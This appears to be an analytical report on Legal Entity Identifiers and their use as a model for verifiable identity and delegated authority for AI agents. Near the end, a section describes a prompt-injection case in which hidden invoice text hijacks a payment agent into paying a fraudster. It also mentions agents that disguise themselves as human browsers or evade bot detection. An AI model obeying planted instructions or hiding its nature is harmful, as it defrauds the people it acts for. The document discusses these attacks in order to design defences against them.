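India used bank lending to extend LEIs to companies that do not trade derivatives. In November 2017 its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), told banks to require LEIs from their large corporate borrowers. The threshold was a total exposure of 500 million rupees, then about $8 million. According to Mondaq's *RBI Mandates LEI Code for Large Corporate Borrowers*, a borrower without a code could not renew or enlarge its credit. The schedule depended on the size of the exposure and ran until December 2019, according to Roy's *No credit to corporates without identification number*.

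The codes go into a central database of large loans. Suppose a textile company borrows 600 million rupees from each of five banks. Each bank knows about its own loan, but if all five report the same LEI, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) can see that one company owes 3 billion. The RBI also asked banks to encourage large borrowers to get codes for their parents, subsidiaries and associates, so that it could see the total debt of whole groups.

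The rule made banks responsible for enforcement. Banks already had to check their customers, and they controlled the loans those customers wanted. A company that needs to roll over an $8 million loan will not give it up to avoid a fee of less than $100. The central bank only had to supervise the lenders instead of pursuing thousands of borrowers.

The Financial Stability Board's 2019 figures provide a rough test of whether Indian firms would have registered without a requirement. All of India's 20 largest banks and 18 of its 20 largest non-financial groups had an LEI at the top of their group, but only 3 of its 20 largest insurers did. India then had LEI rules for derivatives, securities, banks and large loans, but none for insurance. The pattern is consistent with even large firms waiting for a rule, though the sample is tiny and some of the big industrial groups may also have needed LEIs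 for derivatives.

Taxmann's *RBI mandates ‘Legal Entity Identifier’ for Rs. 50 crore plus cross-border deals* describes how India first required the LEI in derivatives and other financial markets, then for large borrowers, large payments and, from October 2022, cross-border transactions of 500 million rupees or more. RBI's *Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) for Borrowers* (2022) extended the loan rule to companies owing 50 million rupees and to many more lenders. The RBI has since withdrawn that notice, but in March 2026 it made the LEI compulsory for everyone taking part in the financial markets it regulates. Over the next quarter, India had the fastest LEI growth of any country, at 7.1%.

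### The American joint standards

US regulators have adopted the LEI in joint data standards but have not finished the rules that would require firms to use it. US agencies had built up more than 50 incompatible systems for identifying companies, by GLEIF's count. The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 required the main financial regulators to agree on common standards, including a nonproprietary identifier. Nine agencies chose the LEI and published the joint standards in the Federal Register (2026) on 25 June 2026.

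The joint rule took effect on 1 October 2026 without changing what any firm has to report. Seven of the nine agencies must now write rules of their own, which have to take effect within two years of the joint rule. An agency may require the LEI, ask for it only from firms that have one, accept a lapsed LEI, or keep its own identifier if the LEI would be impractical or too disruptive. The American standard could therefore produce any of the three types of rule that the Financial Stability Board described.

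The agencies received more than 150 comments on their draft. Some critics argued that a code that costs money to obtain cannot be "open", as the Act requires. The agencies replied that the Act is about free use of the data, and anyone can download and republish LEI records at no charge. Other critics wanted an estimate of the cost to small firms and local governments before the agencies committed to the LEI, because they feared the agencies would treat it as settled in later estimates. The agencies answered that they could not estimate the cost without knowing which reports would require an LEI. That is true, but it means the nine agencies chose a standard without estimating its cost to the smallest firms.

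### Who pays and who gains

Companies that register pay for the system through fees. In May 2016 the three largest issuers charged $160 to $219 for a new LEI and $103 to $159 for each yearly renewal. By 2019 a company in almost any of the Financial Stability Board's member countries could find an issuer that charged $65 or less for a new LEI and $50 or less for each yearly renewal. In 2026 the US agencies put American fees at about $50 to $100 for registration and the same for each renewal, so the steep fall seems to have ended. Companies also spend time filling in the forms, which US derivatives regulators once estimated at two hours.

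Most of the benefit of an LEI goes to parties other than the entity that holds it. Regulators can add up exposures and follow one trader across several markets. Large banks spend less time matching customer records. Industry associations told the Board that a code linked to a national registry could save up to 30 minutes per customer, and GLEIF and the consultancy McKinsey estimated that investment banks could save over $150 million a year. That estimate excludes the cost of introducing the LEI, and GLEIF is not a neutral source because it manages the LEI system.

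Citi has about 700 codes. Renewing them at $50 each would cost about $35,000 a year, a trivial sum for a bank that also deals with thousands of other firms' codes. A bakery pays much less, but its customers already know who it is, so it buys a code mainly to help its bank and the bank's regulator keep better records.

The mismatch follows from the founders' decision to make the data free for anybody to use. This decision otherwise served the system well, but it meant that the system could charge only the entities in the database.

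GLEIF and the regulators have tried to shift some of the cost. Under one scheme, a bank that has already checked a new customer's documents can obtain the LEI on the customer's behalf, which saves the issuer work. According to the FSB, 22 organisations had signed up by 2024. Under another scheme, a business registry obtains LEIs for every company on its register. Bhutan plans to issue one to each of its legal entities.

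### Why voluntary use never took off

In 2019 the Financial Stability Board found that LEI coverage was still too low for adoption to spread without legal requirements. Identifiers become more useful as more people have them, so with enough coverage, banks might rely on the LEI and the remaining companies might get one to make dealing with banks easier. Five years later the Board still named cost and weak incentives for voluntary adoption as the main obstacles.

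The bank with LEIs for 4% of its Asian customers still needs its old identification methods for the other 96%. This makes partial adoption difficult, because the bank has to maintain the LEI as an extra system, and most of the savings come only when nearly every customer has one.

The trade publication A-Team Insight observed that the industry's collective action problem had become one for regulators. Italy's central bank would benefit if foreign borrowers had LEIs, but only foreign authorities can require most of them to get one. A country whose firms trade little abroad bears the cost of a requirement but gets little of the benefit.

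A simpler explanation is that companies already had good identification numbers. Most countries give each company a registration or tax number at little or no cost. Switzerland's is free, and the Swiss considered extending the LEI to all companies but decided against it. Indonesia told the Board that its domestic identifiers were sufficient. In the Board's survey, 41% of respondents said other identifiers hindered adoption of the LEI, and 41% said they did not.

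In Italy's register of bank loans, the LEI added little for Italian borrowers, whom the register already identified by tax code without difficulty. The register identified foreign borrowers by name and country, so "ABC S.A." and "ABC Société anonyme" could look like two companies, which made the firm's total debt seem smaller than it was. The LEI reduced those errors.

European loan data suggest that the gap in LEI coverage among foreign companies involves few borrowers but a lot of money. Companies outside the EU made up only 0.2% of the borrowers without an LEI, but they owed 18% of that group's debt, about 110 times as much per borrower as the rest. Cheap national registration numbers cannot explain why these companies had no LEI, because numbers from dozens of foreign countries are a poor way for a European regulator to keep track of them.

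Fees don't fully explain low coverage either. Chinese companies could already get an LEI for free in early 2019, yet issuers with a code accounted for only 36% of the country's securities by value. Adoption accelerated after the government made the code mandatory. It seems that most domestic firms had no use for a second identifier, even a free one, and that LEIs for many international firms would have benefited others more than the firms themselves.

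### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked at 30 prominent agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. They counted several ways in which a product might reveal or hide that it is an agent:

| Documented practice | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No stated policy of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Publishes a stable name for its web requests and the internet addresses they come from | 7 |
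| Sends requests that resemble a person browsing with Chrome | 6 |
| Signs each web request cryptographically | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. Websites can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes, so it is much stronger evidence of identity than a name.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers. They did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 products may disclose more than their developers promise in the documentation. The figures count products rather than agents in use, so one popular product could account for more web traffic than the other 29 together.

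The mill could not use any of these practices to find out who had sent an order. A signed request from ChatGPT Agent proves that it came from OpenAI's product, but not whether the user was the restaurant chain or a fraudster. Business platforms generally leave it to the companies that build agents on them to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The index therefore measures less than the identity binding that Chan and colleagues proposed, and most products lacked even the practices it measures.

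### Which operators would volunteer

An operator gains from an agent ID when somebody treats identified agents better. A website that blocks unknown bots might let in an agent that proves where it comes from. A bank might want customers to be able to tell its agent from an imitation. A software company that sells agents to large firms may need an ID because those firms' security departments insist on one. Operators like these have a reputation to protect and probably have little to hide.

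For others, an ID is a liability because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user, and so need not obey the file that lists what automated programs should avoid on a website. Browser Use, another product in the index, is advertised as able to get past systems that detect bots.

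Voluntary adoption is harder for agents than it was for companies, because an agent that identifies itself early may lose access that its anonymous competitors keep. A company that got an LEI early received little for its money, but nobody refused to trade with it for having one.

The case for agent IDs is also weaker where other identifiers exist, as it was for the LEI. If the restaurant chain has a customer account with the mill, the mill already knows whom to bill, and an agent ID would add little. The ID becomes useful when the agent orders from a supplier that doesn't know the chain, just as the LEI helped Italy identify foreign borrowers.

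Fees on the scale of the Legal Entity Identifier's would be affordable if each operator of AI agents needed one identifier, but not if every running instance did. A restaurant chain would pay $50 to $100 a year for a single code. If it had to register each of the 500 copies and sub-agents that restock its kitchens, it would pay $25,000 at $50 each, and it would need new identifiers the next time it started them.

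### Where a requirement could take hold

India's rule worked because companies had to pass through a bank to get something they wanted. Agents have a few similar chokepoints.

The closest match is in payments, where a bank or card company could refuse to let an agent spend money unless it carried a link to a registered operator. Since May 2025 the Bank of England has required the LEI for payments between financial institutions in CHAPS, the main British system for large transfers. The FSB suggests that countries introduce such requirements in stages, by type of entity or size of payment. A rule for agents could likewise begin with large purchases and later extend to smaller ones, as India's LEI rule did with loans.

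Model providers could also ask operators for a legal identity before serving them. Almost all of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a requirement from these three companies could cover most operators. But nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among providers, and a provider that asked for more paperwork than its rivals might lose business. The three would probably act together only if a law required them to. Even then, the requirement would not cover anyone who ran a downloaded model on their own hardware.

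Large websites and marketplaces could also require identification. They have the clearest motive because they have to deal with unwanted agents, but they can apply the rule only to agents they recognise. An operator might avoid it by making its agent resemble Chrome, as six products do.

The difference between coverage by value and coverage by number would matter a great deal for agents. An identifier required for agents that make large payments might soon cover most of the money that agents spend. That kind of coverage was a success for the LEI because financial risk is roughly proportional to the money involved. But an agent can do serious harm without paying anyone, for example by sending fraudulent messages to 10,000 pensioners or searching company networks for weaknesses. A payment rule might never cover such an agent, so a requirement would have to apply at the model provider or at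 the websites and services the agent uses.

A requirement at any of these points would also have to specify which identifier counts, and GLEIF has a financial interest in that choice. Issuers pay it a fixed fee for each LEI they manage, and these fees came to $18.6 million in 2025, nearly all of its income. In that year's annual report, Kech cites the coming of AI agents as a reason verifiable identity for organisations is becoming essential. GLEIF is a non-profit and lost about $400,000 that year, but its budget grows with the number of LEIs. It would gain if payment companies or model providers asked operators for an LEI instead of a national company number. For the mill, a national number would work just as well whenever the buyer was in the same country.

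## Credentials that prove who authorised an agent

GLEIF prints its own LEI, 506700GE1G29325QX363, at the foot of its press releases. Anyone can copy the code onto an invoice, and a customer who looks it up will find a genuine record for a Swiss foundation. A fraudster's agent could quote the restaurant chain's LEI when ordering flour. The mill could confirm that the chain exists, but not that it had authorised the order.

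An LEI is public, so it cannot work as a password. To prove a connection with the chain, the agent needs something that only the chain could have given it. Most proposals use digital signatures for this.

### Signatures and credentials

In RSA, an older signature method, a private key makes a signature and the matching public key checks it. As an example with small numbers, suppose the chain's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7.

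1. The chain's computer reduces the order to a short number, its fingerprint. Say this is 4.
2. To sign, the computer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
3. To check the signature, the mill raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the fingerprint of the order.

If somebody changes "two tonnes" to "nine tonnes" on the way, the fingerprint changes too, perhaps to 5. The signature still produces 4, so the mill rejects the order. Anyone could work out the private key in this example by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys are far too large for that. GLEIF requires at least 128 bits of cryptographic strength, so an attacker would need roughly 10³⁸ guesses.

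A verifiable credential applies the same technique to a statement about someone. An issuer signs a statement such as "the holder of this public key is the chain's finance chief". A relying party checks the issuer's signature and then asks the holder to sign a fresh random message. A thief who has copied only the credential cannot sign that message without the private key.

The relying party still has to decide whether to trust the issuer. A fraudster can set up as an issuer and sign anything.

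### From GLEIF to a named officer

In the verifiable LEI (vLEI) system, each issuer holds a credential from an issuer above it, in a chain that leads up to GLEIF. GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Glossary* (2026) calls this a "chain of trust". A mill that trusts GLEIF's key can use that key to check the credential of a finance chief it has never met.

| Who signs | Who receives the credential | What it establishes |
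|---|---|---|
| GLEIF | A qualified vLEI issuer | The issuer may issue, check and revoke vLEIs |
| The qualified issuer | A company | This key belongs to the company with this LEI |
| The qualified issuer, on the company's instructions | A company officer | This person holds this official role, such as finance chief |
| The qualified issuer or the company itself | Another representative | This person has this functional role, such as buying supplies |

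Qualified issuers sign a contract with GLEIF and must pass its evaluation every year. GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Primary Document* (2026) requires the company's LEI to be in good standing, so a lapsed LEI cannot support a valid vLEI.

The most demanding step is linking an officer to a key. GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out the procedure, which for the restaurant chain's finance chief would go roughly like this:

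1. She proves who she is with an identity document, or with a national digital identity such as India's Aadhaar or Singapore's Singpass. If the chain's representative already knows her well in her role, the representative may only need to check her legal name.
2. She joins a live video call with the representative and shares the identifier for her new key. The representative sends a message unique to that call, she signs it, and the representative checks the signature.
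3. Enough of the chain's representatives sign an instruction to the qualified issuer, which names her and her role.
4. The issuer looks up the chain's LEI and confirms her name and role in an official source, such as a business registry. If there isn't one, it can accept notarised articles, board minutes or a certificate of incumbency.
5. The issuer holds its own video call, compares her with her identity document, and repeats the signing test. Then it issues the credential.

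If the issuer cannot confirm the official role, it must refuse this credential, but the chain may request one for a functional role instead.

This procedure is much stricter than an LEI application, and unlike an LEI, an officer's credential names a person whose identity the issuer has checked. The LEI record for Golden Sheaf, the fraudster's shell company, led only to a registered address. With an officer's credential, an investigator would also have somebody to question, though that person might be a front who knows nothing about the business.

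At a company with a single employee, that employee is the representative, the officer and the person who signs the instruction, so the issuer provides the only outside check. The rules also ban video filters and avatars during the calls, but enforcing the ban depends on the people on the call noticing a convincing one.

### Keeping track of keys

The finance chief might have to replace her private key because she lost her laptop or a thief copied the key. Anyone who checks her signature therefore has to know which key was valid when she signed.

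The vLEI gives every key holder an identifier that stays the same when the key changes. A log records each key change, and new entries can only be added at the end. Each entry carries a signature and a link to the entry before it, so nobody can alter earlier entries undetected.

Suppose the finance chief starts with key A on 1 March. She also creates key B, stores it somewhere safer, and commits to it in the log as her next key. In May a thief copies key A. The thief can sign documents as the finance chief, but cannot take over her identifier, because the log will accept only key B as the replacement. She discovers the theft on 1 June, switches to key B and commits to a new key C. In July anyone can see from the log that key A was valid from March until June.

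The thief might still sign a document in July and date it 20 May. To guard against this, an issuer can put a fingerprint of each credential in the log. The fingerprint's position shows whether the credential came before or after the change of key, whatever its written date. But anything the thief signed and logged in May looks genuine until the finance chief finds and revokes it.

Outside computers called witnesses check the entries, sign them and keep copies, which makes it harder for a holder to show different histories to different people. However, the holder chooses the witnesses and may act as one, so the protection depends on which ones she picks. Other computers, called watchers, can keep copies even if she did not choose them.

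The credentials are linked in a similar way, with each one referring to the credential it depends on by a fingerprint of that credential's contents. A relying party starts with the finance chief's credential and follows the links to the company's, then the issuer's, and then to GLEIF. If someone has altered or revoked any of these credentials, every credential that depends on it fails verification.

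This design depends heavily on GLEIF's own key. Several people have to sign together to use it, and outside organisations can step in if too few of them are available. A relying party still has to trust GLEIF to qualify honest issuers, much as it already trusts GLEIF to accredit the issuers of ordinary LEIs.

### Project Aperta and the state of adoption

GLEIF's framework gives no figures for the number of qualified issuers or the number of vLEIs in use. As of March 2026, its objectives still included making it "easy and profitable" for organisations to start issuing vLEIs, which suggests the market is young.

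A 2026 experiment with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is weak evidence of progress with the vLEI. GLEIF (2026) describes the experiment as a use of the ordinary LEI, and its press release explains the vLEI only in background material. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* nevertheless reported the experiment as a vLEI test.

BIS's *Project Aperta* (2026) describes a prototype that connected the systems banks use to share customers' financial data in Brazil, Hong Kong, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In one scenario, a small company opened a bank account abroad by letting its home bank share its records. In the other, a buyer and seller went through a trade deal from contract to payment. The LEI was one of the data fields. The participants proved their identities to one another with X.509 certificates, the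 older kind that also secures websites.

Six banks, seven other firms and Aperta's eight partners took part in the tests, which used invented data and a prototype that was not connected to live banking systems. BIS concluded that the links were technically feasible but that real use would need changes to law and regulation. The results are therefore some evidence for using LEIs in cross-border banking data, but not that the vLEI works at scale. The tests also did not cover whether a company had authorised an agent.

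### The Agent Mandate Credential

The vLEI chain ends with a person. Griffin and colleagues propose a delegation credential, the Agent Mandate Credential, that would add one more link, from that person to an agent. It would state what kinds of action the agent may take and for how long, any transaction limits, and whom the agent may deal with.

Their main example is a finance chief who authorises a treasury agent to exchange currency. Suppose the restaurant chain has branches in Britain and often has more pounds than it needs. Its finance chief signs a mandate that lets an agent convert pounds into euros between the chain's own accounts, up to £40,000 at a time, from 1 to 30 September.

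On 14 September the agent finds a surplus of £31,000. It prepares an instruction to the chain's payment provider and attaches the whole set of credentials. Before moving any money, the provider would:

1. use GLEIF's key to confirm that the vLEI issuer is qualified;
2. check the issuer's credential for the company, and confirm that the LEI belongs to its customer, the restaurant chain;
3. check that the finance chief holds her role and that her key was valid when she signed the mandate;
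4. check that the mandate names this agent's key and that the same key signed the instruction;
5. confirm that nobody has revoked any of the credentials;
6. compare the instruction with the mandate: £31,000 is under the limit, the date falls in September, and both accounts belong to the chain.

The provider then makes the exchange. It would refuse a request for £45,000, one made on 1 October, or one from a copycat agent that had the credentials but not the key.

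The agent never needs the chain's banking password. The provider keeps the account credentials, and the mandate proves only that the agent may request a certain kind of transaction. This is better than giving the agent a login, which usually lets its holder do everything the account allows. The agent also signs a record of each action, so the chain can later reconstruct what it did.

Placing the agent's identifier under the finance chief's shows who is answerable for the agent, but ties the agent to one employee. If she left and the chain revoked her role credential, the treasury agent would stop working until her successor issued a new mandate.

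### What remains unsettled

The Agent Mandate Credential is a proposal, and Griffin and colleagues leave much of it for an industry group to settle:

- **The format.** Nobody has defined the credential's fields or the rules for checking them. Two providers could interpret "up to £40,000" differently, with one applying it to each trade and the other to each day.
- **The provider's interface.** Payment providers have no standard way to receive a set of credentials with a payment instruction and check it. The paper treats this as the critical condition for adoption, since a mandate is useless if the chain's provider cannot read it.
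- **Sub-agents.** The paper has no answer yet on whether agents may pass on their authority, and the pilot it outlines for supplier payments leaves out chains of agents altogether.
- **Strength of evidence.** Identity checks have recognised grades, and the vLEI requires a minimum one for officers. Mandates have no such scale, so a provider cannot easily tell a carefully checked mandate from a careless one.
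- **Changes to the agent.** The company, its cloud provider or an outside service could vouch for which software the agent is running. Griffin and colleagues prefer the company, mainly because the credential would then lead back to a legal entity.

The paper tentatively favours creating a new credential over reusing the vLEI's existing one for functional roles, because a role credential would describe the agent as if it were a person with a job in the company. The mandate avoids that problem by describing only what the agent may do.

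### Other designs and what they prove

Several other systems also attach signatures to agents, but they prove different things. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026), an internet draft from October 2026, comes closest to GLEIF's plan. It proposes a way to record an agent's owner by LEI. The draft has one author, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed it.

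The draft separates three levels of checking. First, a bank may already know the company behind the agent from its own customer checks. Or, second, it can look up the agent's signed identity document, find an LEI in the owner field, and confirm that the company exists. The document shows only that its issuer named that company as the owner. Third, the bank needs a vLEI bound to the agent's identifier to prove that the company itself vouches for the agent. Role credentials can then show which person authorised it.

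Hood also requires the bank to record which level it used. This would matter in a dispute, because "we checked the LEI" could otherwise mean any of the three levels. If GLEIF's service is unavailable, the result is "indeterminate". The bank may still accept the agent, but it has to record that it did so without a valid result.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing web requests, as ChatGPT Agent does, has a narrower aim. The signature shows which service sent a request, but usually not which customer the service was acting for.

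Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed requests to let a merchant confirm that a shopping agent belongs to Visa's programme and see whether it has come to browse or to pay. Visa launched it in October 2025 with partners including Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe. According to Griffin and colleagues, Visa has been processing transactions by agents since that December. Visa can move faster than GLEIF here because the merchants and banks it needs already belong to its network, but merchants then rely on Visa to decide which agents to trust.

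Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on what the buyer agreed to. The user either confirms a particular purchase or approves rules in advance for the agent to follow when buying. The record of this approval is meant to link the user's intention to the payment.

The authenticated-delegation proposal by South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues builds on OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "log in with" buttons. It uses one token for the user, one for the agent and a third that records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The system can work for private individuals, who cannot get an LEI. But the user's token is only as reliable as the login provider's check of who the user is, and many providers ask only for an email address.

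| Design | Agent | Operator | Authority | User's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEI in an owner field | Yes, through a signed document | Named, but the company may not have agreed | No | No |
| vLEI with Agent Mandate Credential | Yes, by its key | Yes, as a legal entity | Yes: the officer, actions, limits and dates | Only the general terms of the mandate |
| Web Bot Auth | The service, but not usually the running copy | The agent's provider, but not usually its customer | No | No |
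| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, as a member of Visa's programme | The agent's provider, with some data about the shopper | Partly: browsing or paying | Partly |
| Google's AP2 | Partly | The user, more than any company | Yes, for a purchase or a set of rules | Yes, if the user confirms the purchase |
| South and colleagues | Yes, by its token | The user, as the login provider knows them | Yes, within stated limits | Partly, through the permissions the user gives |

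The flour order shows why the last column matters. A vLEI and a mandate would have proved that the chain had allowed the agent to buy flour, so the order to the wrong mill would have gone through. Under AP2, the kitchen manager could have seen the mill's name on a confirmation screen and stopped the purchase. But if the manager had approved a rule in advance, such as "reorder flour when stocks are low", the mistake would have gone through under AP2 as well.

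A person who has to confirm every purchase also saves less time by using an agent. Confirmation makes more sense for a new supplier or an unusually large order than for a weekly delivery from the same mill.

These designs can work together. A website could use Web Bot Auth to recognise the service, a mandate to identify the company and its limits, and AP2 to record the purchase. But each relying party would need to support several new standards, and Griffin and colleagues list coordination between them as an unsolved problem.

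### A valid mandate and a misbehaving agent

Even a perfect set of credentials proves only that someone granted the authority, not that the agent used it as that person intended. An agent can depart from those intentions in at least three ways.

The agent may have changed since it was authorised. Suppose the restaurant chain replaces the model behind its treasury agent on 10 September but keeps the same key. The mandate from 1 September still passes every check, although the finance chief approved an agent that behaved differently.

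The agent may misunderstand its task, as it did with the flour, even when its signature on the order is genuine and the purchase is within its limits.

Somebody may also hijack the agent. A language model reads both its instructions and its working material as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers opens an invoice with a hidden line saying that the mill has a new bank account. If the agent acts on this, it will send the mill's money to the fraudster and sign the payment with its own valid key, so the fraudster doesn't need to forge or steal a credential.

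In that case the credentials could make matters worse. A provider that might have questioned a large payment from an unknown program could be reassured by a full chain of signatures leading back to the finance chief. The record would also show, correctly, that the company's own authorised agent had ordered the payment.

Attestation, in which the computer running the agent signs a statement about its software, partly solves the first problem. A cloud provider might vouch for a fingerprint of the program, which would change when the chain installed a new model. Griffin and colleagues left open how to prove, at the moment the agent acts, which software it is running. Even if someone solves this, attestation will not catch the false invoice, because a hijacked agent is still running the software that the company approved.

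### Checks at the moment of action

Griffin and colleagues reply that a credential was never meant to do this job alone. When the company issues a mandate, it sets fairly stable terms, such as who may exchange currency and up to what amount. When the agent acts, a separate program, which they call a policy engine, decides whether that particular transaction should go ahead. The policy engine can use information that did not exist when the finance chief signed the mandate, such as a new sanctions list or a budget change.

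The treasury agent's limit shows why both are necessary. A mandate for £40,000 per exchange would permit ten exchanges in an hour, or £400,000. If the finance chief adds a monthly limit of £200,000, somebody has to keep a running total, because the signed mandate does not change as the agent spends. A single payment provider can do that, but if the agent uses two providers and neither sees the other's transactions, each could allow the full £200,000.

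The policy engine could check the false invoice's payment against a list of approved suppliers and their bank accounts. The fraudster's account would not be on the list, so the engine would block the payment even if the hidden text had persuaded the agent to make it. This works only if the agent cannot edit the list or override the engine.

Terminal 3, a security company, has a design that treats the AI model as untrusted and lets it only plan. Separate software on protected hardware holds the keys, applies the rules and signs the transactions. This is meant to ensure that a hijacked model can request a bad payment but cannot make one. The paper that describes the design has two contributors from Terminal 3 and gives no test results for it. The principle is sound, though, and banks already apply something like it when one employee prepares a payment and another releases it.

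It also matters who runs the engine. The paper discusses the company's bank, the payment network, an identity body such as GLEIF, a specialist start-up and the company itself as candidates, each with commercial reasons to want the role. The bank seems the natural choice for the restaurant chain, because it already screens payments and knows the account balance. A large company might prefer to keep its rules and supplier list in-house, but few small companies could maintain such a system.

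A policy engine can enforce only the rules somebody has written. If the two mills with similar names had both been on the approved list, it would have let the flour order through. It would also allow an approved supplier to use hidden text to sell the chain twice as much flour as it needed, as long as the order stayed under the limit.

For this reason, the scope of a mandate may matter more than the strength of its signatures. The treasury agent can move money only between the chain's own accounts, so a hijacker could waste some of the money on fees and poor exchange rates but could not steal it. An agent allowed to pay any supplier up to £40,000 has equally good credentials, but a hijacker could steal £40,000 with a single invoice.

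## Renewal, revocation and the cost of checking

The finance chief's mandate for the treasury agent lasts a month, and the restaurant chain confirms the LEI record behind it once a year. Either can go out of date much sooner if, for example, the finance chief resigns, the chain moves its headquarters, or a thief copies the agent's key.

### What happens when an LEI lapses

Every LEI record shows the company's renewal deadline. To renew, the company usually pays a fee and has the issuer check its details again. If it doesn't renew by the deadline or within any grace period the issuer allows, the issuer marks the LEI as lapsed.

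Wolf (2015), then GLEIF's chief executive, stressed in *Data Quality and Risk Management* that a lapsed LEI "remains valid". The code still identifies the same company. The record may also be correct, since some companies skip renewal when none of their details have changed. But nobody has confirmed it recently, so a bank that looks up the address cannot tell whether the company is still there.

A record in good standing can be wrong too. If the restaurant chain moves the day after it renews, it should tell its issuer promptly, but the next scheduled check is almost a year away. Anyone who spots the old address can challenge the record. GLEIF reports that in August 2026 issuers took five days on average to close a challenge, half as long as in July, and that about 80% of challenges led to a correction.

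Lapsed records are harder to correct, because an issuer generally cannot change one without the company's agreement. The Financial Stability Board described other problems in 2019. A company that changes its name without updating its record might end up with a second LEI. After a merger, it may be unclear which code survives. Lapsed records also lack new kinds of data, such as the parent-company fields that issuers began to fill in from 2017.

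### How many codes are current

At the end of the second quarter of 2026, 62% of active LEIs (1,926,977 of 3,106,013) were in good standing. GLEIF also gives a renewal rate of 57.1%, which is lower mainly because a new LEI is in good standing for its first year without being renewed. Issuers assigned about 361,000 codes in the year to June 2026. Without those codes, the share in good standing was 57.0% (about 1.57 million of 2.74 million).

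The share of LEIs that have lapsed has risen as the system has grown, from about 22% in September 2015 to about 30% in March 2017 and 38% by mid-2026.

Issuers can do little when a company lets its LEI lapse. According to *The Power of Transparency* (Wolf, 2017), an issuer can remind the company to renew, but after that it can only change the record's status. GLEIF cannot penalise an issuer for having many lapsed codes. Any real pressure to renew has to come from regulators, or from banks and trading partners that refuse to deal with a company whose LEI has lapsed.

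### Do companies renew where somebody checks?

If renewal depends on outside pressure, it should be more common where the law requires it. The Financial Stability Board's review allows a rough test. In 2019, 12 of the 24 jurisdictions it covered required renewal for at least one use, counting South Africa, which had only a draft rule. Renewal rates averaged 68% in those 12 jurisdictions and 64% in the other 12.

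A gap of four points is small, and individual countries do not fit a simple pattern either:

| Country | Renewal rate, January 2019 | Renewal rate, second quarter of 2026 | Mandatory for any use in 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 92% | 89.8% | Only implicitly |
| India | 93% | 78.5% | Yes |
| Germany | 76% | 74.4% | Yes |
| Russia | 53% | 28.6% | No |
| China | 57% | 2.2% | No |

These countries are at the extremes, because GLEIF's 2026 report lists only the five highest and five lowest rates.

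A rule's existence seems to matter less than the consequences of ignoring it. In the EU, about 350,000 parties to derivatives contracts had to keep their LEIs current, and fewer than 1% of the codes in their trade reports had lapsed. This figure somewhat overstates the rule's effect, since a company that stops trading can let its code lapse without appearing in any report, but companies that kept trading nearly always renewed.

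Many other rules accept a lapsed code from one side of a trade. TRAction's *LEI Status Requirements* (2025), a guide from a firm that files trade reports for its clients, describes several of them. British, Australian and Singaporean derivatives rules reject a new report if the reporting firm's own LEI has lapsed, but accept a lapsed LEI for the other party. European securities rules make much the same distinction between a broker and its client. Canada accepts lapsed codes for both parties.

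The split is reasonable because a broker can renew its own LEI but cannot make a client renew. But it also lets a client register once to satisfy the "no LEI, no trade" rule and never renew. This may help explain why 55% of British LEIs and 60% of American ones had lapsed by April 2026, according to LEI Worldwide's *LEI renewal* (2026).

LEI Worldwide, which sells renewals, offers two other explanations for lapses. The first is that providers in Britain and America compete to issue new codes rather than to keep old ones current. This fits the United States poorly, since GLEIF ranks the country as the second least competitive market for LEI issuers. The second, which is more believable, is that the employee who registered the company leaves and the reminders go to an inbox nobody reads. A missed reminder does the most damage where a lapse has no immediate consequence, because nothing else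 alerts the company.

India does impose such a consequence. RBI's *Legal Entity Identifier Code for participation in non-derivative markets* (2018) made lapsed codes invalid for transactions in the markets RBI regulates, and RBI's March 2026 rules also require a current LEI. Even so, India's renewal rate fell by more than 14 percentage points between 2019 and 2026. During that period, its loan rules reached many smaller companies, some of which may need a current LEI only when they borrow.

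Japan is the real exception, with the highest renewal rate in 2026 and no explicit renewal rule in 2019. One possible reason is that professional managers look after many of its codes. Of Japan's roughly 13,000 LEIs, 8,067 belong to entities that report fund relationships. But this cannot fully explain Japan's rate, because about a third of Irish LEIs also belong to such entities, yet 34% of Ireland's codes have lapsed.

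### A target of 100,000 codes

China shows what can happen when a government pushes registration without renewal. In late 2020 its central bank and three other regulators published a plan for the LEI. The plan's targets for mainland China were 30,000 codes by the end of 2020, 50,000 by the end of 2021 and 100,000 by the end of 2022 (Tan 2021, *Spotlight on China*).

By April 2026 China had 100,945 LEIs, and LEI Worldwide calculates that 98,349 of them had lapsed. The total is so close to the target that officials and issuers may have stopped promoting LEIs once they reached it, though this is an inference from the numbers. Codes were free for Chinese companies in 2019, so a later fee could also have discouraged renewal. China's lapsed codes alone do not explain the worldwide problem, because about 36% of codes elsewhere have also lapsed.

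A government that set a target for registered agents could repeat the mistake. An operator might register 500 agents in a week to comply, then replace all of them without updating the register. The number of registrations would look impressive, but a mill that looked up an agent would probably find an entry for one that no longer existed.

### Why agents cannot wait a year

A yearly check is no use for an agent that runs for a few minutes, and even a long-lived agent's permissions can change quickly. The restaurant chain might raise a purchasing agent's limit for the week before Christmas and lower it on Boxing Day. If a thief copies an agent's key, the chain needs to revoke it within minutes.

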